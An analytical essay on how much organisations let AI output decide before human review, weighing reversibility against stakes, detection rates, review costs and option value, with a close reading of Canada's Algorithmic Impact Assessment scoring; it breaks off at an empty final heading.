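# Scaling reliance on AI advice to the reversibility of the decision

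## Reliance, review and what it means to undo a decision

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how much its output can determine before a person reviews it. A common answer is to base this on reversibility, meaning how easily someone can undo the result. For example, an AI system at a software company might re-sort the queue of customer emails. If the new order is worse, an employee can restore the old one with a click. In a hospital, another system might analyse a patient's scans and blood results and recommend amputating a foot. If the recommendation is wrong and the surgeons follow it, the patient loses the foot permanently. Most people would let the email system run by itself but would want a surgeon to examine the patient before any amputation, even if the two systems made mistakes equally often.

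The rule behind that intuition is that the harder a decision is to undo, the less it should rest on AI output alone.

Official and expert guidance now contains versions of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for human decisions at defined points, "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action". Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is more specific. The January version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require human approval before irreversible actions, and its examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. (IMDA published version 1.5 in May.)

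Reversibility had a much smaller place in Singapore's guidance six years earlier. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which the country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued in 2020, sets the degree of human involvement by a matrix of the probability and severity of harm. The reversibility of harm appears in a footnote, among other factors that an organisation may consider relevant. The 2026 framework probably gives reversibility more prominence because it concerns AI agents, for which the question of undoing an action comes up at every step. Agents carry out these steps themselves by calling tools such as databases, email or payment services.

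*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, names five properties that should limit how far an organisation automates an action. It ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost", meaning that someone who can undo a mistake has only the repair to deal with. This argument holds only if somebody notices the mistake in time and can reverse it in a way that repairs what went wrong. Whether a check beforehand is worthwhile also depends on how often the AI errs and how good the checkers are.

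### Degrees of reliance

Reliance means letting an AI output settle or shape a decision, and it comes in degrees. At the lowest level, a person consults the AI, as when a doctor reads its suggestion along with everything else and then decides. At the next level, the AI drafts a letter or prepares a payment, and a person must approve it before it is sent. This is review before the act. At a higher level, the output takes effect at once and a person checks it later, either in every case or in a sample, which is review after the act. At the highest level, the AI acts and nobody checks what it did.

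Graded scales like this are much older than today's AI. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automation into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Their scale for decisions has ten levels. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it carries out a suggestion if the person approves or, one level higher, unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At the top, it acts and ignores the human. Their main test for choosing a level was the effect on human performance, but they also considered the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The idea that more serious errors call for less automation was therefore already present in 2000. The reversibility rule focuses on one aspect of seriousness, which is how much of the consequences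 someone can undo afterwards.

IMDA describes four arrangements for approving an AI agent's actions. A person may approve every step, only significant steps such as writing to a database, or only critical steps such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. In the loosest arrangement, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The two middle arrangements differ only in which actions need approval, so reliance depends more on the individual action than on the system. The same agent can read files without approval and still need approval to delete one.

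Review can prevent an irreversible action only if it happens before the action is taken. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, observes that if an agent commits an irreversible action before asking a person, the exchange is "notification rather than control". The person may still learn something from the notice but can no longer stop the action.

A signature does not show how much the signer relied on the machine either, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS cites Durham Constabulary, an English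 police force that began using a tool in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score, which often came close to determining the decision. When operators rely on a system this heavily, the EDPS would have organisations treat it as if it ran on its own.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would let organisations relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, but IMDA warns that people are especially likely to over-trust a system with a good record. A good record can therefore justify fewer checks while tending to make the remaining ones worse. Experiments can show how often reviewers catch errors.

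### Four meanings of undoing

People use "undo" to mean at least four things: reversing the decision, restoring the state before it, compensating for the loss, and correcting the system so it does better next time.

Suppose a company's AI agent answers a complaint on a public page and mentions the customer's medical condition. Twenty minutes later an employee sees the message and deletes it. This reverses the decision but does not restore the prior state, because strangers have read the message and some may have copied it. The company can pay the customer compensation. Its engineers can also stop the agent from mentioning health in public replies, but that protects only future customers.

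Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have a full record of the prior state. The person or system undoing the change must already be able to restore that state without help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The employee in the example meets the first two requirements but fails the third, as anyone would once readers have learned something. Many organisations offer an audit log as their safeguard, but it may meet only the first requirement.

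Restoring an earlier version can itself do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer then made legitimate changes, and the researchers restored the saved copy. This brought back the original text but erased the other writer's work. A procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two sets of changes were in separate paragraphs, and did not apply the merge when they overlapped. Once other people have built on a mistake, restoring the exact earlier state may no longer be what anyone wants.

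Compensation is weaker than restoration. A refund, for example, returns the money but doesn't undo the effects of going without it for weeks. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action that can be compensated for can still cause serious harm, or affect people before the compensation arrives. This helps explain why IMDA lists payments as irreversible actions even though refunds are common. The payer usually can't restore the balance unless the recipient or a bank sends the money back.

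Correcting an AI system is different work from correcting one of its outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people retrain or redesign the system to prevent future harm. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is exercising real-time oversight, while a designer who notices over many cases that the model's performance is drifting, and retrains it, is exercising systemic oversight. An organisation that announces it has fixed an AI error may mean either, and retraining the model does not correct the wrong reports patients already have.

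Someone can successfully challenge a decision without the harm being undone. For example, they may win an appeal months after losing their flat because of the decision. The PDPC footnote, however, treats people's ability to obtain recourse as a corollary of the reversibility of harm. A decision is reversible on paper if there is a formal way to reverse it, even if nobody uses it in time or it does not repair the harm.

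*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a paper on automated planning, distinguishes two kinds of reversibility for actions whose outcomes are uncertain. An action is weakly reversible if, for each outcome, some possible course of events leads back to the earlier state. It is strongly reversible if a policy, meaning a plan that covers whatever situation arises, guarantees the way back (under a technical assumption about chance). By analogy, a right of appeal gives weak reversibility at best, because it works only if the person hears of the decision, files on time and persuades the reviewer. The paper also sets a budget for reversing the action. A shopping agent may safely put an item in a cart if removing it costs little, but may need human approval before placing an order that is expensive to return.

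### Reversibility and stakes

Stakes are how much is lost if an error is never corrected. They vary independently of reversibility, which leaves four combinations.

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Re-sorting a queue of customer emails | Sending a customer a thank-you note with a misspelt word |
| **High stakes** | Locking a hospital's staff out of patient records, when an administrator can restore access in a minute | Amputating a foot |

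The thank-you note can't be unsent, but it isn't important enough to justify hiring a reviewer. The lockout could kill a patient if it lasted, even though reversing it takes only a minute. An organisation that considered only reversibility would hold the note for approval and let the lockout through without review.

Waghmare and Sufi therefore refuse to use reversibility in place of severity, and IMDA lists high-stakes actions and irreversible actions as separate grounds for requiring approval. Under this approach, the lockout needs approval because of its stakes, but the note still needs approval too, because "sending communications" is on IMDA's list of irreversible actions. Read literally, that list would require an email agent to get approval for every message. IMDA itself warns of alert fatigue, and a reviewer who has already approved two hundred harmless notes is less likely to notice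 a harmful one.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applies a narrower rule. Its examples of irreversible actions also include emails to third parties, along with financial transactions and changes to live databases. But it considers review after the fact insufficient only where the irreversibility of the outcome leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The message about a customer's illness could well meet that condition, but the misspelt note does not. This seems the better rule, though it is harder to apply. Two emails sent with the same tool can differ completely in what they put at risk, so a list of action types is no longer enough.

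### The recovery window

The hospital lockout is easy to undo only soon after it happens. The recovery window is the time within which someone must find an error for the reversal to work. Some windows have a fixed length, as when a service keeps deleted files for thirty days. Others close when an outsider reads the message or a colleague builds on the altered file, and nobody can predict when that will happen. A window can also depend on details that a user has no reason to know. In one browser set-up that Waghmare and Sufi tested, reopening a closed tab could bring back a draft from a plain text box but not one from a richer editor.

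Being able to reverse a decision for a limited time helps only if someone notices the error within that time. Suppose a company reviews a random 5% of its AI's decisions at the end of each 30-day month, and staff can reverse a wrong decision only within seven days. On the day of the review, only the decisions from the last seven days, about 23% of the month's total, can still be reversed. The reviewers check 5% of those, so even if they recognise every error they see, they find just over 1% of the month's errors in time, unless the people affected complain first. This share of errors noticed within the recovery window is the detection rate, and it is this low even though every decision was reversible for a week. The EDPS makes the same objection to sampling in general terms, saying that the harm may already have happened before the review and that errors outside the sample may never be found.

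Nobody can restore elapsed time. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, separates an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which are only partly reversible. The paper treats time already spent as sunk and leaves it out of the model. That is reasonable for planning a rollback, but time may be all that a waiting person loses. If the re-sorted queue were in an emergency department instead of the software company, a nurse could still bring back the old order with a click, but a stroke patient whom the AI had moved down the list would already have waited two hours for treatment.

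For the same reason, doing nothing can be irreversible too, so holding an action for approval isn't always the cautious choice, even though it seems to leave everything as it was. Suppose an AI system detects what looks like a theft of data from a company's network and asks an engineer for permission to disconnect the affected computer. Someone can reconnect the computer in a minute, but the company can't undo the theft of any data taken while the system waits. Here reversibility is a reason to let the AI act first and review the action afterwards.

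*Builder, Defender, Breaker* handles such cases with a separate criterion, time-criticality, which is the time available for the decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the data will be gone in four minutes and a proper review takes twenty, the ratio is 0.2. A person cannot approve each action in time, so the company has to choose between letting the system act without approval and not automating the response. Gaube and colleagues likewise count the potential harm of inaction alongside that of an incorrect intervention.

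The amputation has the same structure. If an infection is spreading up the leg, the patient may lose the knee, or die, if surgery is delayed by a week. Operating and waiting are then both irreversible, so the surgeons can't use reversibility to choose between them and have to weigh how likely and how bad each outcome is. They need to examine an AI system's advice to wait as carefully as its advice to operate.

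## When checking first is worth its cost

Suppose a company lets an AI system read incoming invoices and pay those that look valid. Occasionally the system pays one it should have refused. The company could have an employee approve every payment first, or it could try to recover mistaken payments afterwards. Approval takes up the employee's time on every invoice, including the great majority that the AI got right, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough loss. It prevents less loss when the company can easily reverse mistaken payments.

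### The expected harm of an error

The comparison needs seven quantities. The figures are only illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| p | The AI's error rate | 2% of payments |
| L | Loss from an error that nobody corrects | $1,000 |
| d | Detection rate: the share of errors that someone notices within the recovery window | 90% or 20% |
| r | Share of the loss that a reversal recovers | 95% |
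| k | Cost of carrying out the reversal | $20 |
| q | Catch rate: the share of errors that a reviewer stops beforehand | 50% |
| c | Cost of one review | $5 |

Take a wrong payment that has already gone out. With probability 1 − d nobody notices in time, and the company loses L. With probability d somebody notices. The company then recovers the share r, bears the remaining L(1 − r) and spends k on getting the money back. The expected harm, H, is the average of these two outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

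H = (1 − d)L + d[L(1 − r) + k] = L(1 − dr) + dk

A review changes something only if the AI has made an error (probability p) and the reviewer catches it (probability q). The catch saves H and not the full L, because the company would have put some of these errors right later anyway. On average, one review therefore saves q·p·H, and review before the act pays when

q·p·H > c

| Situation | H | Saving from a $5 review | Does it pay? |
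|---|---|---|---|
| Someone usually notices in time (d = 0.9) | $163 | $1.63 | No |
| Someone rarely notices in time (d = 0.2) | $814 | $8.14 | Yes |
| The company can recover nothing (r = 0, k = 0) | $1,000 | $10.00 | Yes |
| The same, with a weak reviewer (q = 0.2) | $1,000 | $4.00 | No |

In the first two situations, the company can recover 95% of the money if it asks in time. They differ only in the chance that somebody notices the error, so that chance decides whether the company should review. The break-even detection rate is about 54%. The company in the previous section that sampled 5% of its decisions each month found just over 1% of its errors in time to reverse them. At that rate H is $989, so a mistaken payment that staff could reverse for a week is almost as costly as one they could never reverse.

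Improving detection may therefore be a better use of money than review. Suppose the company sends a notice of each payment to the manager who ordered the goods, and this raises d from 0.2 to 0.9. The expected harm per payment falls from $16.28 to $3.26, a saving of $13.02. Reviewing each payment instead would save $8.14 and cost $5.

A weak reviewer can cost more than they save, even when a payment can't be reversed. The reversibility rule most strongly favors a check when the money could go to a fraudster who empties the account within minutes. But a reviewer who stops only one error in five saves an average of $4 per payment and costs $5, so the company loses $1 on each payment it sends for approval. The reviewer would have to catch at least a quarter of the errors to be worth the money. This doesn't justify letting the AI pay such invoices unsupervised, since each would then carry an expected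 loss of $20. The formula only compares review with no review. If neither is good enough, the company can improve the reviewer or the AI, or stop using the AI for irreversible payments.

### What the simple formula leaves out

The errors a reviewer catches may be the obvious ones, but the formula treats them as a random sample of all errors. A reviewer will probably stop an invoice for $90,000 from a firm that normally charges $9,000, but the accounts department would probably have noticed it a week later anyway. An invoice for $1,350 that should have been $1,250 may get past both. If reviewers mainly catch what others would have noticed in time, review saves less than q·p·H.

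It also treats q, the catch rate, as fixed, although alert fatigue can lower it. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, people who approve every action at high volume catch fewer errors than they would by auditing a sample of actions within limits set beforehand. If so, a company can't assume that the catch rate from a trial with fifty invoices will hold for five thousand.

Reviewers can also do damage. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a similar formula for systems that read invoices and bank statements. It compares the expected loss from accepting an output with the cost of review plus the expected loss that remains after review. If the company can recover nothing and reviewers introduce no errors, the two rules are the same. But Lonkar says an organisation should also count correct outputs that reviewers wrongly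 change and time spent in a queue.

Let w be the cost of delay per case, f the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn, and m the loss each time they do. Review now pays when

q·p·H > c + w + (1 − p)·f·m

Suppose reviewers refuse 1% of valid invoices and each refusal costs $200 in late fees and apologies. Because most invoices are valid, this adds an average of $1.96 to the cost of each review. In the case where someone rarely notices errors in time, a review still saves more than it costs ($8.14 against $6.96). If the queue also costs the company $2 per invoice in lost early-payment discounts, a review costs more than it saves.

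For identical invoices, the formula favors reviewing either all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same answer for agents whose errors stay separate, but not for agents whose errors spread, as when an agent records a wrong bank account and then uses it for later payments. When errors spread, each unreviewed action does more harm as more actions go unreviewed, so reviewing only some of them can be cheapest. In the paper's example, the harm from one isolated action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, so the all-or-nothing rule would favor reviewing none. Once errors spread, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

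### Option value

A review takes time, and new information may arrive in the meantime. Economists studying other decisions have attached an extra value, called option value, to keeping a choice open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to preserve a wilderness or develop it when nobody yet knows which will turn out better. Development is irreversible, but a society that preserves the land can still develop it later. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Dixit and Pindyck made the corresponding argument about firms in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices before deciding.

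Suppose an AI system recommends moving all of a company's orders to a cheaper supplier. There is a 60% chance that the move works, which is worth +100 (in thousands of dollars), and a 40% chance that the goods are poor, which is worth −120. The old supplier won't take the company back. Moving now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

This is more than zero, so a simple comparison of moving with staying favours the move. But the company could also order a test batch, which costs 10 including the delay and shows whether the goods are any good. It would then move only if they were:

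0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50

Waiting is worth 38 more than acting, although acting had a positive expected value.

If the old supplier will take the company back, the bad outcome improves from −120 to −20. Moving now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, slightly more than the 50 from waiting. But this assumes that the company always finds out about the poor goods in time. If the probability of that is d, moving now is worth 12 + 40d, which exceeds 50 only when d is above 95%.

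Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the environmental and investment versions of option value are formally equivalent. Both equal the expected result of choosing after the uncertainty clears up minus the expected result of the best choice made without that information. In the supplier example, this is 60 − 12 = 48, before subtracting the 10 that waiting costs. Option value before such costs can't be negative, because someone who learns more can ignore the new information and choose as before.

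Delay alone adds no value. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026), a mathematical treatment of decisions whose options expire, distinguishes three plans: choosing and acting now, choosing now but acting later, and waiting to choose until the information is in. For the irreversible move to the cheaper supplier, the first plan is worth 12, the second 2 and the third 50. An AI recommendation that sits in an approval queue for a week and is then approved reflexively follows the second plan, so the organisation bears the losses from delay without learning anything. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a similar point about AI planners. A plan that can switch course is better than a fixed one only if the planner observes something before the irreversible outcome that changes what it should do next.

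A human reviewer is usually less reliable than the test batch. If the company pays 10 for a review that catches half of the bad cases, waiting for the review is worth 26. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of them, waiting is worth 11.6, slightly less than acting now without a check.

Waiting is also less valuable when people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the consequences arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Often it doesn't. A company may be unable to tell whether a new order for its email queue helps customers until it tries one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this in an AI assistant's choice between asking a question and acting. If the user can correct an action, the assistant learns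 from the correction, so acting has information value, which disappears if the action ends the matter. Reversibility can therefore favour acting first, both because mistakes do less harm and because the assistant can learn from them.

*The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* finds that when an investment is fully reversible, uncertainty has no effect on when to make it. Fully reversible decisions are rare, and relying on AI usually isn't a yes-or-no choice like Arrow and Fisher's. An organisation can automate a tenth of its decisions this year and half of them the next. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that irreversibility favours holding back in more kinds of investment problem than economists had recognised, but also finds that this can fail to hold when people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

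### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

The invoice formula used a single error rate for every payment. But an AI system's confidence may be near certainty for one invoice and close to guessing for the next, and a company can review only the second. The standard rule for choosing which cases to review comes from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Under this rule, the machine rejects a case, meaning it gives no answer, whenever the expected loss from answering is higher than a fixed loss assigned to rejection.

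*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works out when a machine choosing between two answers should decline to decide. If declining is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, the machine should choose yes when its estimated probability of yes is above 80%, choose no when that probability is below 20%, and decline in between.

The supplier decision has the same structure if the chance of poor goods varies from case to case. When the move is irreversible, the company should move without testing if that chance is below about 8%, stay put if it is above 90%, and pay for the test in between. If the company can reverse the move and cut the loss to 20, it should still test first, but only when the chance is between 50% and 90%.

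In the invoice example, p now means the chance of an error in one particular payment. Review is worth its cost when p is above c/(qH). This threshold is about 6.1% when someone usually notices errors in time, 1.2% when someone rarely does, and 1% when the money cannot be recovered. Even if a company doesn't review ordinary reversible payments, it should review one that the AI has a 10% chance of getting wrong. With the weak reviewer, the threshold for irreversible payments rises from 1% to 2.5%, so a company should send fewer cases to a worse reviewer.

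Chow's original rule has no equivalent of q. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that the rule is the special case in which whoever receives the rejected case is always right. Later work on "learning to defer" accounts for the expert's mistakes. The rule also needs reliable probabilities. Lonkar warns that a system can be well calibrated on each small piece of text it reads (right 99% of the time when it is 99% sure) and still give a misleading probability that the whole document is correct.

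It is sometimes harder to put a price on an error than to estimate its probability. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, note that the loss from an error and the loss from rejection, where the machine leaves the case to a person, may come in different units. A hospital can price an hour of a surgeon's time more easily than the loss of a patient's foot. It could instead set the highest average loss it will tolerate among the cases the machine decides, or the share of cases the machine must decide. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank cases by expected loss and apply a cutoff. Someone still has to choose the cutoff, and the ranking still needs a measure of how bad each error is. If a hospital ranked cases only by how unsure the machine was, it might ask a surgeon to check an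 appointment reminder before an amputation decision that the machine was slightly more sure of.

### Does reversibility add anything to expected loss?

In the invoice formula, reversibility matters only through H. A $1,000 payment that the company can usually recover has an H of $163, and so does a $163 payment that it can never recover. With the same error rate and the same reviewer, the formula gives the same result for both. This suggests that reversibility is only one part of expected loss, and that an organisation that has worked out the expected loss no longer needs to consider it.

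The arithmetic is correct, and it rules out a common mistake. An organisation that has already included the difficulty of reversal in H shouldn't demand extra review on the grounds that the action is irreversible, because that would count the same difficulty twice.

But many calculations of expected loss leave out the possibility of learning. Fisher describes the usual shortcut of replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages before choosing. In the supplier example, this gives 12 for moving and nothing for staying, and leaves out the plan worth 50. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on digital tasks that resist automation, argues that most AI systems have the same weakness because their designers treat a decision as a one-off calculation. The objector can rightly reply that 50 is an expected value too. Accounting for option value means including the plan to wait among those an organisation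 compares, not adding a separate kind of value.

In practice, though, nobody knows the expected loss exactly, and reversibility limits the damage from a bad estimate. Suppose the company believes that its AI gets 2% of payments wrong when the real figure is 6%. If it reviews nothing, it loses $6.52 more per payment than it expected where it can usually reverse errors, and $40 more where it can't.

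Reversibility also reduces the evidence that a company needs before it can stop reviewing. Lonkar uses the rule of thumb that a system with no errors in n independent cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that the error rate is below the 1% threshold for irreversible payments, the company needs about 300 cases without an error. For payments that it can usually reverse, the threshold is 6.1%, and about 50 cases are enough. Invoices from the same supplier are not independent, so the real numbers would be higher. A company that has just installed a new model rarely has a record that long for its rarest and most serious decisions. For those, reversibility may be the only part of the expected loss that it can judge with any confidence.

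### Sunstein on irreversibility

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has both defended and criticised the idea that irreversible harms deserve special treatment. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that almost any choice is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and a couple who divorce have still been married for those years. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how someone describes it, and every act counts if the description is narrow enough.

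Sunstein adds that losing a wisdom tooth, like the misspelt thank-you note in the previous section, is permanent but too minor to justify special precautions. On one reading, irreversibility only makes a harm more serious, which is close to the expected-loss objection. Every option may also carry an irreversible loss, as with the surgeons who had to choose between operating and waiting. Sunstein's example is climate policy, where emissions stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but money spent cutting them can't be recovered either.

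These points count much more strongly against a rule that sorts actions into reversible and irreversible ones than against a rule that treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, measured by what it would cost to restore the earlier state. The invoice formula already works this way. Lost time is part of the loss that no reversal recovers, so it lowers r without making the whole act irreversible. Pulling the wisdom tooth has an r of zero, but L is small, so H is small too. When both acting and waiting do lasting harm, the organisation has to estimate the harm from each, and the harm from waiting is included in w.

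Sunstein treats losses that money doesn't measure separately. People who object to the extinction of a species mean that something unique is gone and that its value was different in kind from money, not just that it would take a very large payment to make up for it. The patient who loses a foot could say the same. A dollar figure for L may therefore be useful for deciding how many reviewers to hire, but it doesn't fully account for what the patient has lost.

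Treating reversibility as a matter of degree doesn't remove the problem of how to describe the loss, because r depends on which effects someone counts. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops a family's housing benefit and an official restores it six weeks later with full back pay. Then r is close to 1 if the loss is only the missing money, but much lower if it includes the eviction notice that arrived in the fifth week. An agency that wants to automate the decision has a reason to count only the money, so it matters a great deal who sets r.

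## Canada's scoring of automated government decisions

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system on real clients. In it, the department itself rates how reversible the decision's effects are. The answers add up to a score, which places the system at one of four levels. The system may decide cases by itself at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

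### Who completes the assessment

About 97 federal institutions must comply with the directive, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute, and the directive doesn't bind the armed forces or national security systems either. The directive covers systems that a department built or bought after April 1, 2020, and older ones that the department has changed significantly.

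The directive covers systems that assist an officer's judgment in a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if they don't use AI or make the final decision. For example, a system might summarise an application or estimate the chance of fraud. A program that only enforces a minimum age written into a regulation isn't covered, because it doesn't replace any judgment.

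The official responsible is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program. The department completes the questionnaire when it starts designing the system and again before launch, and then publishes the final answers.

### From points to levels

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions, together worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. The data section is worth up to 55 points, and the impact section, which includes reversibility, is worth up to 52. The percentage of the 169 points that a department scores determines the level.

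Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, ask what the department has done to reduce the risks. Topics include consultation, data quality, privacy and audit trails. A department that earns at least 60 of these points (80%) may deduct 15% from its risk score.

That deduction can change who makes the decision. A system with 95 risk points has 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department also has 60 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. A person then no longer has to make the final decision, even if none of the department's mitigation measures make a wrong decision easier to reverse.

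The table shows what each level required under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Share of points | Human involvement | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | The system may decide without a person | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system may decide without a person | At least one expert | None |
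| III (high) | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 after consulting on a draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft keeps the dividing line between Levels II and III. At Levels I and II, it adds requirements that people take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, people must review the system's output for "accuracy and appropriateness". The draft also requires the assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II. The adopted directive numbers some clauses differently, so the draft is better evidence of the government's intent than of the wording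 now in force.

Levels III and IV therefore require review before the government acts, while review afterwards is enough for Levels I and II. Neither text sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Under the draft, departments are to record each time a person overrides the system, which would help measure whether review works. But a low number of overrides could mean either that the system rarely errs or that reviewers rarely notice its errors.

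### What happened to "irreversible and perpetual"

Reversibility used to be more prominent in the official descriptions of the levels. An earlier version of the page on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* said the levels "are distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". The 2023 directive described the usual effects of Level I decisions as "reversible and brief", and those of Level II decisions as "likely reversible and short-term". It said Level III effects were ongoing and could be difficult to reverse, and Level IV effects were "irreversible and perpetual".

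The current page defines the levels by the amount of impact, from "little to no" to "very high". According to the page, they also vary with reversibility and duration, the context in which the system operates and the risks of its data.

The change came from the directive's fourth review, which began in the summer of 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed rewriting the appendix that describes the levels so that it would "more accurately reflect the assessment areas" in the questionnaire. The consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and departments could use the old questionnaire until the end of 2025.

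The draft appendix still covered reversibility, but moved it from a separate sentence at each level into the main description. Level I decisions would have "little to no, easily reversible, and brief impacts", while those at Level IV would have "very high, irreversible and perpetual impacts". The draft also added descriptions of the system's context and data. The review's explanation therefore suggests that officials wanted the description to match the scoring, not that they had come to think reversibility mattered less.

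Both the old and new wordings pair large effects with difficult reversal and small effects with easy reversal, so neither has an obvious level for a severe harm that an official can reverse in a minute, like the hospital lockout, or for a trivial one that nobody can reverse, like the misspelt thank-you note. The scoring can deal with such cases because it has separate questions about size and reversibility, but reversibility carries very little weight in the score.

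### How much reversibility counts

In published assessments, the answer "Reversible" adds one point to the risk score. On the separate question about duration, effects likely to be brief add one point and effects that may last for months add two.

Except on yes-or-no questions, the worst answer is probably worth four points. In the older questionnaire, the impact section was worth up to 42 points. Three yes-or-no questions accounted for 10 of those, and the other eight scored questions, including those on reversibility and duration, accounted for the remaining 32, which is four points each if they all had the same maximum.

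By this count, changing an answer from reversible to irreversible adds three points to the score, and changing the duration from brief to perpetual adds another three. These six points are 4.8% of the old maximum of 126, or 3.6% of the current maximum of 169 if the current questionnaire has kept the same weights. Each level covers about 25% of the total, so the two answers can change a system's level only when its score is already close to a boundary.

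Under the same scoring, a department adds four points if its system exchanges data with other IT systems, and another four if the data comes from several sources. Each of these adds more points than a decision being irreversible rather than reversible.

The Government of Canada's published code for the tool gives each answer a fixed weight, and the tool adds up the weights. Irreversibility therefore adds the same three points whether the decision concerns a parking permit or a deportation, whereas in the previous section's expected-harm formula it matters more when the possible loss is larger.

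A department that called a decision irreversible might also give higher answers to the five questions about how much it affects people's rights, their equality and privacy, their health, their economic interests and the environment. Raising all five answers from lowest to highest, along with those on reversibility and duration, would add 21 points to the score. This is only 17% of the old maximum, or two-thirds of the width of a level. A system that makes grave and permanent decisions can therefore stay below the level at which a person must decide if it scores low on the technical questions.

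The questionnaire is used to choose safeguards for a whole system, so it's reasonable to count factors such as poor data, which can make errors more common. But a points total can't guarantee that a person decides whenever a serious effect is irreversible. A department could still count those factors and make human decisions a separate requirement in such cases.

### When the department doesn't know

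The tool's instructions tell departments to "select the lowest score option" when they don't know the answer to a question. On reversibility, that option is "Reversible". A department that doesn't know whether people recover from its mistakes therefore gets the same score as one that has followed up its cases and found that they do.

The same instruction is cautious when applied to the mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether its system keeps a proper audit trail gets no credit for one. But in the risk questions a low score means low risk, so a department that doesn't know the answer is scored as if the risk were low.

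The instruction does less damage if the department finds out the answer before launch, when it has to complete the questionnaire again. Early in the design, officials may not know enough to answer every question, and always choosing the worst answer could make a harmless project look dangerous. But the instruction also applies to the second assessment, when the system will soon affect people. An "unknown" at that stage is useful information, and nobody can see it in the published score.

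The three points at issue will rarely change the level by themselves, but several unknown answers together could. New systems are likely to have the most unknowns, and the department has the least experience of how their errors turn out. A better rule would let departments answer "unknown", score that answer as if the effect were irreversible, and lower the score once they had evidence.

### A work permit system

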